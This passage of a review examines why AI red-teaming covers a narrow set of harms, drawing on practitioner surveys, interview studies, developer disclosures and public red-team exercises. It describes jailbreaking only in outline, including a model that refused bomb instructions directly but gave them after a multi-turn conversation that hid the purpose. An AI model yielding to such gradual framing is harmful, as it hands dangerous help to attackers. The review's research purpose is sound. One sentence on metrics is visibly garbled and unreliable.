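|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Which values matter most | First in the ratings, behind fairness in the top-five task | Both in the top five |
| Khan and colleagues | Whether each principle is significant | Third (70%) | Transparency first (78%) |
| Pant and colleagues | Which principles they had heard of | First | Fifth and sixth |
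| Olson and colleagues | Which ethical problems their employer's software has | First (42 of 164 mentions) | Transparency fourth, fairness not in the top five |

Only two of the four groups of researchers asked people what they considered important. Pant and colleagues asked 100 practitioners which AI principles they had heard of, and people can know about a principle without caring about it. The percentages they report fit a total of 355 answers, which would mean that about 64 of the practitioners had heard of privacy as an AI principle and about 43 had heard of fairness. Practitioners most often said they knew about such principles because of their workplace's rules. University was not among the listed reasons, and only two people wrote it in.

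A list of problems is also a poor measure of priorities because staff at a company that worked hard on fairness might have few fairness problems to report. Olson and colleagues say the descriptions they collected can't be generalised.

Sampling could produce much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose 80% of practitioners who work on AI ethics would put fairness in their top five, compared with 40% of other practitioners. If half the people in a survey work on ethics, 60% of the sample will pick fairness. If only a tenth do, 44% will. An open call on Twitter and a paid panel of information technology workers could easily differ this much.

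The same problem affects surveys that recruit at conferences. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that one large survey of AI researchers left out the two main AI ethics conferences.

Khan's sample also differs in that 29% of its members practised law. One might expect lawyers to stress transparency and accountability, the two principles that ranked above privacy. The margin was small, with 77 people considering transparency significant and 69 privacy.

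The American public in Jakesch's study also gave privacy its highest rating, and few of those people have jobs that privacy law regulates. This weakens the argument that privacy law sets practitioners' priorities, although Deng and colleagues report that European practitioners often say they learned about privacy from the EU's data protection law. Practitioners may value privacy for the same reasons as everyone else.

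### Hopes and worries about AI

Newer surveys about AI as a whole have found practitioners and the public much further apart. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and more than 1,000 AI experts in 2024 for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

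Experts and the public both wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives and worried that regulation would be too weak. An expert can therefore be optimistic about AI and still want more safeguards, so the gap in optimism is weak evidence of which tests the expert would choose.

A European survey by Loakman and Lin (2026), *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar pattern when it compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83% said AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of the practitioners. Yet when people said which areas AI was harming or helping, the two groups put the areas in a similar order. In both groups, more people thought AI was harming the reliability of information than any other area.

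The groups disagreed more sharply about whether companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted work without consent, which 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public favoured. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners have a conflict of interest, since access to more data may help them build better products and advance their careers. Such incentives could explain the gap even if the two groups had the same education.

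About 30% of the public sample in Loakman and Lin's survey worked in technology, though not in AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other public respondents. If a culture common to all technical work made people less worried about AI, their answers should have resembled the practitioners'. But there were only about 60 of them, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, so neither the public sample nor the practitioner sample is representative.

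*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. When they could name only one worry, just 3% named existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. In response to other questions in the survey, 77% were concerned about misinformation, 65% about the use of personal data without consent, 59% about cybercrime and 47% about people spending less time with each other (Tech Brew, 2025).

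The last of these involves no attacker and no technical fault, so AI researchers evidently can recognise a purely social harm. But the answers date from summer 2024, and researchers' worries may have changed as AI has become more capable. Each person could give only one answer, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that the other 97% dismiss existential risk.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters thought risks to society as a whole were more likely and more serious than AI experts did. If tests concentrate on catastrophic harms, that may not be because practitioners fear them more than other people do.

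### Occupation or something else?

AI practitioners differ from the public in many ways besides their work. McClain and colleagues found that men and women differ notably in their views of AI, so part of the gap between experts and the public could come from the shortage of women in the field. Practitioners are also likely to earn more than most people and to work for companies that profit from AI.

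Jakesch and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, but not for income or employer. Loakman and Lin collected only broad demographic information so that people would feel free to disagree with their employers. This may have made the answers more honest, but it made the groups harder to compare.

Olson and colleagues compared practitioners from different backgrounds, but their sample makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one characteristic. Women and Black practitioners were more likely than men and white practitioners to say that their teams considered how a new feature would affect different groups of users. However, 62 of the 217 participants were white men from richer countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and 61 were Black women from poorer countries, mostly in Africa. Comparing men with women in this sample therefore also largely means comparing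 continents, and perhaps kinds of employer.

Asked whether colleagues' identities, such as race or gender, affected how they prioritised ethical issues, 43% of the practitioners said "definitely not". Only 29% said this about colleagues' political views. That fits Jakesch's finding about politics and fairness, though people may not know what influences their colleagues, or may not want to say.

### Language models with practitioners' priorities

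Yamani and colleagues gave Jakesch's three tasks to language models and compared the answers with the practitioners' and the public's. They started with 23 models and studied the eight most consistent in detail, running each prompt 50 times. The eight included versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama that newer models have since replaced.

In the first task, the models' five most frequent choices were the same as the practitioners': fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five had performance instead of fairness. Yamani and colleagues also measured how closely each model's ranking of all 12 values matched each group's, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The models scored between 0.69 and 0.88 with practitioners, and between 0.37 and 0.53 with the public.

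Yamani and colleagues conclude that the models are generally closer to practitioners, but the other two tasks give little support for this. When the models rated values for particular systems, their average match was about 0.68 with practitioners and 0.70 with the public. When they resolved conflicts between values, the averages were 0.86 with practitioners and 0.84 with the public.

The match in the first task could also have come from the models learning from published AI ethics guidelines, rather than from developers passing on their own values. Jakesch and colleagues note that these guidelines tend to agree on five central values, the same five that the models chose. Practitioners could have learned the list from the guidelines too, in which case their answers may partly reflect what their profession has taught them to say about responsible AI.

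The question matters because companies also use language models as judges, which read another model's replies and decide whether they are harmful. If a judge had practitioners' priorities, it could rate some harmful replies as harmless even when testers from many backgrounds had found them. A single model may judge thousands of replies and would repeat the same bias each time, whereas human raters would disagree with one another. However, Yamani and colleagues didn't test models as judges, and a company can tell a judge which harms to look for.

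### Stated priorities and actual work

The fourth task in Yamani's study may be the most useful for this question. The models ranked software requirements by priority, with each requirement representing one of the values. The models had earlier included fairness in their top five values 99% of the time and left performance out. But when they ranked the requirements, fairness dropped, and performance came first or second for the medical, marketing and streaming systems.

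People may be just as inconsistent, but none of the surveys had practitioners do an equivalent task, such as choosing which tests to run on a limited budget. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public on whether AI could have experiences, warns that people's answers may not reflect how they behave. It also recommends separately surveying the researchers who develop the most advanced systems, since their views may differ from those of AI researchers in general.

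Even practitioners who act on their values may be unable to change what their employers do. In Olson's survey, 68 of 181 people said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. About a quarter of those who had noticed ethical problems in their employer's software said they could rarely or never intervene.

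## Interviews with people who build and test AI systems

Surveys can show which values practitioners rank highest, but not how a particular harm gets onto a list of tests or drops off it. Learning that requires talking to the people who write the lists. Two recent interview studies did this, one with people who make or use red-teaming datasets, most of them academics, and the other with red teamers in China, most of them at technology companies. The academics left harms out without anyone telling them to, while some of the company staff said managers had told them to stop looking.

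### Searching for prompts or detecting bad content

A red-teaming dataset is a collection of prompts or conversations meant to draw harmful replies from a language model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched public repositories for people who had worked with such datasets, invited 76 of them and interviewed the 22 who agreed. Twelve had made their own datasets and ten had reused other people's.

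Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red teaming as a search. Out of the endless prompts someone could type into a chatbot, the red teamer tries to efficiently find those that get past its safeguards. They judged their work by its attack success rate and by how broad and varied their search was.

The other two treated red teaming as detecting bad content. One looked for replies that contradicted what a chatbot had said earlier, and the other for hate speech that users had tricked a chatbot into producing. In this kind of work, people label which replies are bad and then measure how well a detector agrees with the labels. The usual measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged replies that the labels call harmful) with recall (the share of harmful replies that the detector flags):

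F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both metrics can hide the benefits chatbot's wrong deadlines. Suppose one tester sends the chatbot 1,000 versions of a request for weapon instructions, and 300 succeed. Another asks it 1,000 ordinary questions about benefits and gets 30 wrong answers, each about a different rule. The first tester has a success rate of 30% and the second has 3%, so the first appears to have done ten times better, even if all 300 successes came from the same trick.

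Suppose people label 100 of the chatbot's replies and mark 20 as harmful. A detector flags 25 replies, including 15 of those 20, so its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is 0.67. Suppose also that ten of the replies labelled harmless contain a wrong deadline. A better detector that also flagged those ten would have an F1 score of only 0.55, because they would count as false alarms.

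A team could test for wrong deadlines with either approach, but someone has to decide beforehand that a wrong deadline counts as a successful attack or deserves a harmful label. If nobody does, the omission won't show up in the metric. The word "coverage" can add to the confusion. One participant used it to mean the range of possible queries that a search reaches, but a search could cover that range very well and still look for only one harm.

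### Where the categories of harm come from

People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definitions of harm. Two participants drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used set of 500 prompts, and another started from BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. The BeaverTails user found that most of its 100 or more harmful actions were the same few actions reworded. Another participant considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy. That inference holds only if the taxonomy leaves nothing out.

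Participants also made their own choices about what to cover. One concentrated on illegal activities and gave less space to fake news about celebrities. This participant cited convenience as well as importance, saying that illegal activities seemed "most important and most straightforward". Another, who was building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

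Some participants noticed harms of the kind that critics say engineers miss. One asked a model in English and Chinese whether prolonged phone use would affect their eyesight. The English answer was that it would certainly ruin their eyesight, while the Chinese answer was not to worry. Another participant said that scholars in the humanities and social sciences were "more sensitive to certain ideas than those of us in computer science". Yet none of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computing.

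The participant who made that remark about other scholars had a background in machine learning and was not keen on research that involves rewriting prompts, because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". This is professional culture, meaning a shared belief about what counts as skill. Writing thirty careful questions about benefit rules would earn little credit by that standard, however many errors the questions revealed.

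### Differences within computing

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the fields people came from shaped how they understood red teaming. They trace the search approach to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the detection approach to natural language processing, which has a long tradition of sorting text into categories.

The participants' profiles support this only weakly. Two of the 22 listed reinforcement learning as their expertise, so most of those who treated red teaming as a search had learned to do so some other way. Five listed NLP, and three of them also treated red teaming as a search. Both people who took the detection approach were among those five, which would happen about 4% of the time if background made no difference. But the researchers had already heard the interviews when they named the two approaches after these fields, which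 makes the match weaker evidence.

Participants' approach seems to be related to whether they tested longer conversations. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. The three who tested longer conversations were the two people who took the detection approach and one of the 20 who searched. The participant who looked for contradictions needed a conversation to find them, so this person's idea of the task probably affected which failures the tests could find. Harm can also build up over several turns. One participant's research found that a model could refuse a direct request for bomb instructions but give them after a conversation that hid the purpose.

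Everyone in the study had a background in computing, so it can't show whether nurses or lawyers would have chosen different tests. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, although the researchers had invited 16 people from industry. The study therefore reveals little about how companies test their products.

The interviews suggest that commercial pressure isn't the only thing that narrows testing, since a PhD student has no product launch to protect. But academics have their own incentives. One participant reused a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made the results comparable. Others mentioned the cost of running models and the difficulty of hiring people to judge replies. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many to read.

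If professional culture influences what people notice, it may also have influenced the researchers, who all trained in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology in particular settings. They conclude that red teamers overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user, and recommend that researchers in human-computer interaction help to fix this. Security specialists reading the same transcripts might have listed other omissions. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and anyone can check that 19 of the 22 tested single exchanges.

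### Testing inside organisations

For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li of Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The researchers also used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Ten participants worked at technology companies and five did research at universities. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

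Ren and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding and fixing harms, one of which is resistance, when an organisation refuses to make the changes that a finding calls for. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when changes are expensive. One was testing a weather prediction system. The red team got in through a back door, paused the sensors that supplied its data and made the system produce false disaster warnings. Leaders first thought that the false warnings might make good publicity on social media. Later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, because they wanted the blue team, which defends the system, to win.

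Inertia means that testers don't look hard for problems in the first place. One participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in that process and become less creative. Another participant's manager said to avoid any attack already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. Of the three obstacles, inertia is the most closely tied to professional culture, because people who work together come to share assumptions about where a system is likely to fail.

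The third obstacle is what the researchers call mediocracy, or doing just enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety. The engineer reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single it out and that the safest company would give its customers a worse service. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of forbidden keywords and checked whether a chatbot used them. They discussed their assigned keywords but had no broader goal to talk about.

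A specialist in risk and crisis management who helped test a government chatbot received a similar list, with 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. The specialist had to write prompts that might make the chatbot repeat them. This is only one case, but it suggests that adding someone from outside engineering to a team may change little if the organisation has already decided what to look for.

Other participants thought about harm more broadly than their employers' procedures required. One, who worked on AI for schools, wanted to test for misleading answers that the company classed as "not good" rather than harmful. Another had surveyed users and found that older people who received one false alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. But when the researchers asked whom red teaming was meant to protect, participants gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of a shopping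 platform.

These are the red teamers' accounts of conflicts with their managers, who might describe them differently. Participants recruited others they knew, which can fill a sample with people who share the same complaints. Keyword lists compiled with the help of government agencies may be more common in China than elsewhere. The published profiles give each person's age, role and employer but not their degree, so the study can't separate the effects of education from those of the workplace.

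### How practice has changed since 2019

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, most of which predate or leave out generative AI. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, practitioners more often described fairness and explainability as priorities for their companies, even if they had no direct responsibility for them.

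Much of this evidence compares different people at different times, so it may partly reflect who agreed to take part. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Their degrees hadn't changed in those three years, so if the shift is real, something after university must have caused it.

Early studies describe developers who discovered bias by accident or checked for it after a casual conversation at work. Since 2023, more practitioners have reported that their companies have regular procedures for testing fairness, and some teams look for bias before they begin to build a model. This change fits better with the idea that technical people test for a harm once they have a name for it, a tool to test for it and scheduled time to do so than with the idea that they are unable to see social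 harms.

Law and company policy explain some of the change. Practitioners in the United States and Britain often said they first took notice when their employers introduced a policy. Australians mentioned their government's ethical principles for AI, and Europeans mentioned data protection law. Expected laws can also have an effect, because companies create roles and procedures to prepare for them.

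Practitioners' views also vary between countries, which makes it harder to attribute them to a single professional culture. In a comparison by Di, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, whereas Chinese practitioners hoped it would reduce regional income differences. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness, but those answers could also reflect a different judgement about which inequalities matter most.

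Greater awareness has not given practitioners the skills to act on it. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners lack expertise or training, including some whose job is to make AI responsible. The gaps are often mathematical. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, though a model can often infer sex from other information. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what any of them measured. Degrees that left out social questions would explain only part of the skills gap, since these practitioners also needed more training in statistics.

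More than 120 studies also mention that employers give this work low priority, so at least half of the 161 must report both problems. Counting complaints therefore can't show which problem matters more.

The studies drew on a narrow pool of participants. Only nine included anyone from Asia, so the interviews by Ren and colleagues cover a region that the literature has largely missed. The review gives conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Many of the studies that recorded gender and race noted that white Western men were overrepresented.

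The methods are narrow too. Besides the two controlled experiments, just three studies involved watching practitioners at work.

### Professional culture or the employer

Researchers disagree about why testing is narrow. Some think testers overlook harms because of their values and backgrounds. Others think testers often see the harms but their employers give them no time, reward or authority to pursue them.

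Gillespie and colleagues argue that values shape which harms get tested for. They describe how AI companies began red teaming while their design teams were still wondering which harms to look for, so red teamers made up their own lists. OpenAI has described starting from "an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusting as it went. Without an outside list, the testers' own ideas of danger have more influence on what gets tested.

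*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), which draws on interviews with 40 developers, gives this argument some support. It reports that developers had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. If so, giving them more power would not be enough. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, adds that dominant AI ethics practices rely on quantification, which sidelines people's lived experience. For example, a claimant's account of losing a benefit would carry less weight than a benchmark score.

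The same researcher had led what may be the best-known study on the other side. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They avoided suggesting principles such as fairness, so that people could describe their concerns in their own terms. The 115 survey respondents had an average of 17 years' coding experience, and the researchers interviewed 21 of them.

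The engineers' most common concerns were military uses of their work (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Few of these are technical faults. One engineer worried about software that tracked how well grocery workers stayed on task, and another about a model for finding customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain. These answers suggest that the engineers didn't think social questions lay outside their job.

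Whether an engineer could get a concern resolved depended on how much it threatened the business. One engineer found an error in software that simulated construction cranes. The company, which had seen several serious accidents in the news, investigated eagerly and fixed the mistake. Another suggested that a virtual reality product should offer different skin colours and work for people with one hand, and was told "nobody asked for it". A third, who worked for a payday lender, thought raising a concern was pointless because the only way to resolve it would be to close the company. Engineers who worried about money or whose visas depended on their jobs found it even harder to object.

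Under this scheme, a wrong appeal deadline is a bug, the easiest kind of problem to raise. The agency wants its chatbot to be right, and nobody's business model depends on the error. If the deadline still goes untested, engineers' lack of power is not a very convincing explanation, unless the company is also cutting the testing budget. Several engineers in the study did describe employers who wouldn't pay for careful work.

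Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns to report, and they say their results can't show how common any concern is. The study shows that some engineers see social harms and can't act on them, but it doesn't show how many engineers never see those harms.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a larger survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. The second answer favours the employer explanation. The regret is harder to interpret, because a developer may have seen the harm at the time and kept quiet, or recognised it only afterwards.

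*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) takes the strongest position on incentives, arguing that safety gaps come from how organisations work rather than from incompetent individuals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes a middle view, arguing that developers have both misaligned incentives and a limited ability to anticipate the outside risks of their systems, and that each problem makes the other worse. The middle view seems the most plausible reading of the interviews. A manager who trained as an engineer may set incentives that reflect engineers' ideas of good work, and staff who never get credit for finding social harms may eventually stop looking for them.

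### Observations that would favour each side

A researcher can separate the explanations by checking whether an untested harm was in the tester's first draft. If it was and a manager deleted it, the employer is responsible, as with the weather system. If it was never there, the tester may not have thought of it, which seems more likely for the academics' single-exchange tests. But testers can learn to leave out anything a manager would reject, so the researcher would have to collect the drafts privately or ask testers what they would add if nobody could refuse.

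Another way is to compare different harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread across many people, take a long time to appear, are hard to trace or fall on outsiders. Its example is sexual images made without someone's consent, where much of the harm falls on the victim. *Brainrot* (2026) similarly suggests that companies concentrate on risks that the law covers, that affect their profits or that are easy to identify, though its authors say the list rests heavily on their own perception.

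Many of the harms that critics mention can't settle the dispute, because both explanations predict that companies will neglect them. The useful cases are those where the predictions differ:

| Possible failure | Familiar from technical training? | Costly to the company? | If culture decides | If incentives decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot leaks the company's customer records | Yes | Yes | Tested | Tested |
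| Chatbot helps someone break into a stranger's computer | Yes | Less so | Tested | Neglected |
| Chatbot insults a customer's religion | Less so | Yes | Neglected | Tested |
| Users slowly become dependent on the chatbot | Less so | Less so | Neglected | Neglected |

Real companies won't fit the table exactly. A break-in that makes the news may cost a company a lot even if the victim is a stranger, and many security tests exist because customers or governments demand them. A researcher would need to estimate the costs before looking at the tests. Otherwise they could make any result fit the table.

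Legal rulings could also help distinguish incentives from blind spots, because a ruling can suddenly change a company's liability for a harm but not its engineers' training. Gillespie and colleagues mention that Air Canada was held liable in 2024 for a false statement by its customer service chatbot. If other companies soon began to check their chatbots' answers about refunds and deadlines, incentives had probably been holding them back. If they knew about the ruling, could afford the tests and still checked only for insults and dangerous instructions, that would be better evidence of a blind spot.

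## Published records of who sits on red teams and which harms are tested

Interviews depend on what testers remember and are willing to say. Published records provide a partial check on those accounts, because developers sometimes describe the people who tested a model, and researchers have counted the harms covered in papers and company reports. If testers' backgrounds affect what they test, teams with different members should cover different harms. The teams in these records do differ in this way, but usually because someone chose the harms first and then looked for people to test them.

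### What developers disclose about their red teams

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the right mix of red teamers from outside the company may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour, in which an AI system acts on its own or tries to gain influence. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation, bias and how pictures represent people mattered more.

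The paper gives no head counts, so readers can learn that OpenAI wanted cybersecurity expertise for GPT-4, but not how many of the testers were security specialists or lawyers. Disclosure is also voluntary, with testers' backgrounds among the details that a developer "might choose to disclose".

Ahmad and colleagues' broad list of possible areas to test includes medicine, law, elections, and bias in hiring and lending, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The examples under law include checking whether a model is overconfident or invents citations, so a red teamer assigned to law might well catch the benefits chatbot's wrong appeal deadline. The list is only an illustration, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) summarises an actual campaign, for the o1 models. Red teamers tried to get past the safeguards, asked for help planning attacks, and tested how the models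 handled the natural sciences and AI research. None of the topics named in the brief summary concerns public services or unequal treatment, though the campaign may have covered more.

Anthropic recruited differently for the exercise in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It invited 405 people, most of whom had applied through a public web page. Anthropic asked applicants about their experience of jailbreaking, which means getting an AI system to ignore its safeguards. Its model Claude 3 Opus graded the answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company admitted the highest scorers. This method suits a test of a defence against jailbreaks, but it also favours people who already think of red teaming as breaking through a defence. A company can therefore reproduce the culture of computer security without requiring a computing degree.

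For an earlier study, from 2022, Anthropic hired crowdworkers and gave them almost no guidance. It asked them to make the chatbot "behave badly" and to decide for themselves what counted as harmful. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reports that some workers wrote a template asking for an insulting term for some group, then changed the group and the first letter again and again. The workers' pay may explain this better than their backgrounds do, since they could finish more tasks in an hour by reusing a template than by writing careful questions about benefits.

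The public record is even thinner for most red teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods. Some required no particular expertise, while others required licensed professionals or security practitioners. Some published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. In 190 of the 228, an automated system rather than a person carried out the attacks, so asking who sat on the red team largely means asking who wrote the system's instructions.

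Public datasets provide more evidence about red teaming at universities than at companies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found 107 red-teaming datasets and repositories. Academics produced 39 alone and 34 with companies, companies produced 19 alone, and open-source communities produced the remaining 15.

### Exercises open to the public

Organisers of public exercises usually say whom they invited and what they asked participants to do. Singh and colleagues attended the first three events in the table, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the other two.

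| Exercise | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON hacking conference, August 2023 | Conference visitors, including community college students | 21 preset kinds of failure, in models from eight developers |
| AI Democracy Projects, January 2024 | State and local election officials, with experts on AI and elections | Five models' answers about elections |
| Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, February 2024 | Participants in an event run with the group Black Tech Street | Uses of AI in areas of Black life |
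| Pilot for the US standards institute NIST, autumn 2024 | Residents, with invitations to technical, legal, ethics and policy specialists | As many rule-breaking outputs as possible, from three models |
| Singapore's red-teaming challenge | People from nine countries, working in different languages | Multilingual and multicultural bias |

A few failures at these events seem to depend on who was there. At DEF CON, a student from a small town in India asked a model about her home town and got only a general answer. In Tulsa, a participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and the model couldn't answer. An engineer from somewhere else would be unlikely to think of either question. But an instruction to "ask about a small place you know well" might have led many engineers to find similar failures, and nobody at the events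 tested this.

A varied group can still test a narrow range of harms. One of the 26 people Singh and colleagues interviewed, who works on responsible AI at a company, said that a list of known risks helps testers start but discourages them from finding new ones, and that even when organisers invite them to go beyond the list, "they often lean back on that list". DEF CON's organisers had chosen their 21 categories before testing began. The NIST pilot invited ethicists, lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, but asked all of them to push models into breaking rules, which leaves out ordinary questions asked in good faith.

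Red-teaming practitioners also disagree about who is qualified to do the work. An expert on AI governance told Singh and colleagues that the field shows "a lack of respect for expertise in testing" and asked why anyone should trust results from people without training. But an academic who audits algorithms said that anyone can use a chatbot, so computer scientists may be less representative of its users than other people are. The right answer probably depends on the failure being tested for. Getting weapon instructions out of a well-defended model may take a practised attacker, but a caseworker would notice a wrong deadline in a model's answer sooner than that attacker would.

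Published records can also omit what red teamers noticed. Some contracted red teamers kept a safety problem from the company that had hired them. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and reporting the problem might have prevented them from discussing it publicly later.

### Evaluators with inside access

In late 2026, a few outside evaluators gained access closer to that of employees. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the nonprofit METR had such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

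These arrangements weaken the employer's control over what evaluators report, but they do less to change which harms are tested, because the scope is set first. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) left out joint evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute because these dealt with subjects other than social impact, such as biosecurity. If joint evaluations keep that focus, inside access will bring closer testing of harms that are already tested.

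This is not evidence that engineers overlook certain harms. We can't tell from the organisations' names what their staff studied, and specialising in biosecurity may be a sensible division of labour if someone with similar access tests for the other harms.

### Which social harms developers report on

Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each on seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The scores were 0 for no mention of an impact, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them. Developers averaged 0.77, and outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

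That comparison favors outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues collected developers' release documents whether or not they discussed social impacts, but found outside evaluations by searching for each impact by name. A developer's report that ignored bias therefore scored zero on it, while an outside evaluation that ignored bias would not have turned up in the search for bias evaluations. The study does show that detailed outside evaluations exist and that developers' own reports are often thin, but it can't show what developers tested without publishing. It also covers models apart from any particular use, so it would have missed a company's checks on the benefits chatbot's deadlines, however careful they were.

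Of the seven impacts, sensitive content got the most consistent attention from developers and outsiders alike, while only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models suggest why. One interviewee said sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the other impacts. Another said companies concentrate on toxic language because it could damage their reputation, and that bias and unequal performance seem less likely to do so. A third said that, "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay".

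Environmental reporting allows a better test of these explanations. The average score for this reporting was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Developers had already shown that they could report this information, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the fall. University training can't explain it either, because the change was too quick. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing.

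Reuel and colleagues also conclude that reporting on bias has declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release. The trend across all developers is less steady. The average score for bias reporting was 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for those released in the third, though different companies released models in each quarter.

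### How researchers measure social harms

Computing researchers have invented hundreds of ways to measure social harms, which suggests that technical training doesn't stop people from seeing them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 such measures from 257 computing papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. Fairness accounted for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. Dignity, solidarity, sustainability and four other principles made up the rest. The review covered only measures of ethical principles, so it can't show how much attention computing gives to social harms compared with other problems.

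Rismani and colleagues found that about 57% of the measures assess the model, 43% assess its output, and 25% assess how people interact with that output, with some overlap. They found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit standard for interpreting the result.

A chatbot that works worse for some groups than for others causes what Rismani and colleagues call a quality-of-service harm, which only 53 of the 791 measures address. A researcher could use one of these measures to compare the chatbot's accuracy in English and Spanish, but the comparison would not show whether the Spanish-speaking claimant believed the wrong answer, missed her deadline and lost her benefit. Professional culture may therefore influence how researchers study a social harm more than whether they study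 it, because calculating a number from a model's output seems more like proper computing work than visiting a welfare office does.

### What AI safety papers study

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models read only titles and abstracts. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they outnumbered papers on AI ethics for the first time. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities, and 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the 4,226 ethics papers.

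Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and usually put studies of social bias in language models in that category. They also didn't count catastrophic risk on its own as a mention of harm to people. So a paper about preventing an AI-assisted pandemic, which would kill people, could count as not mentioning harm to people.

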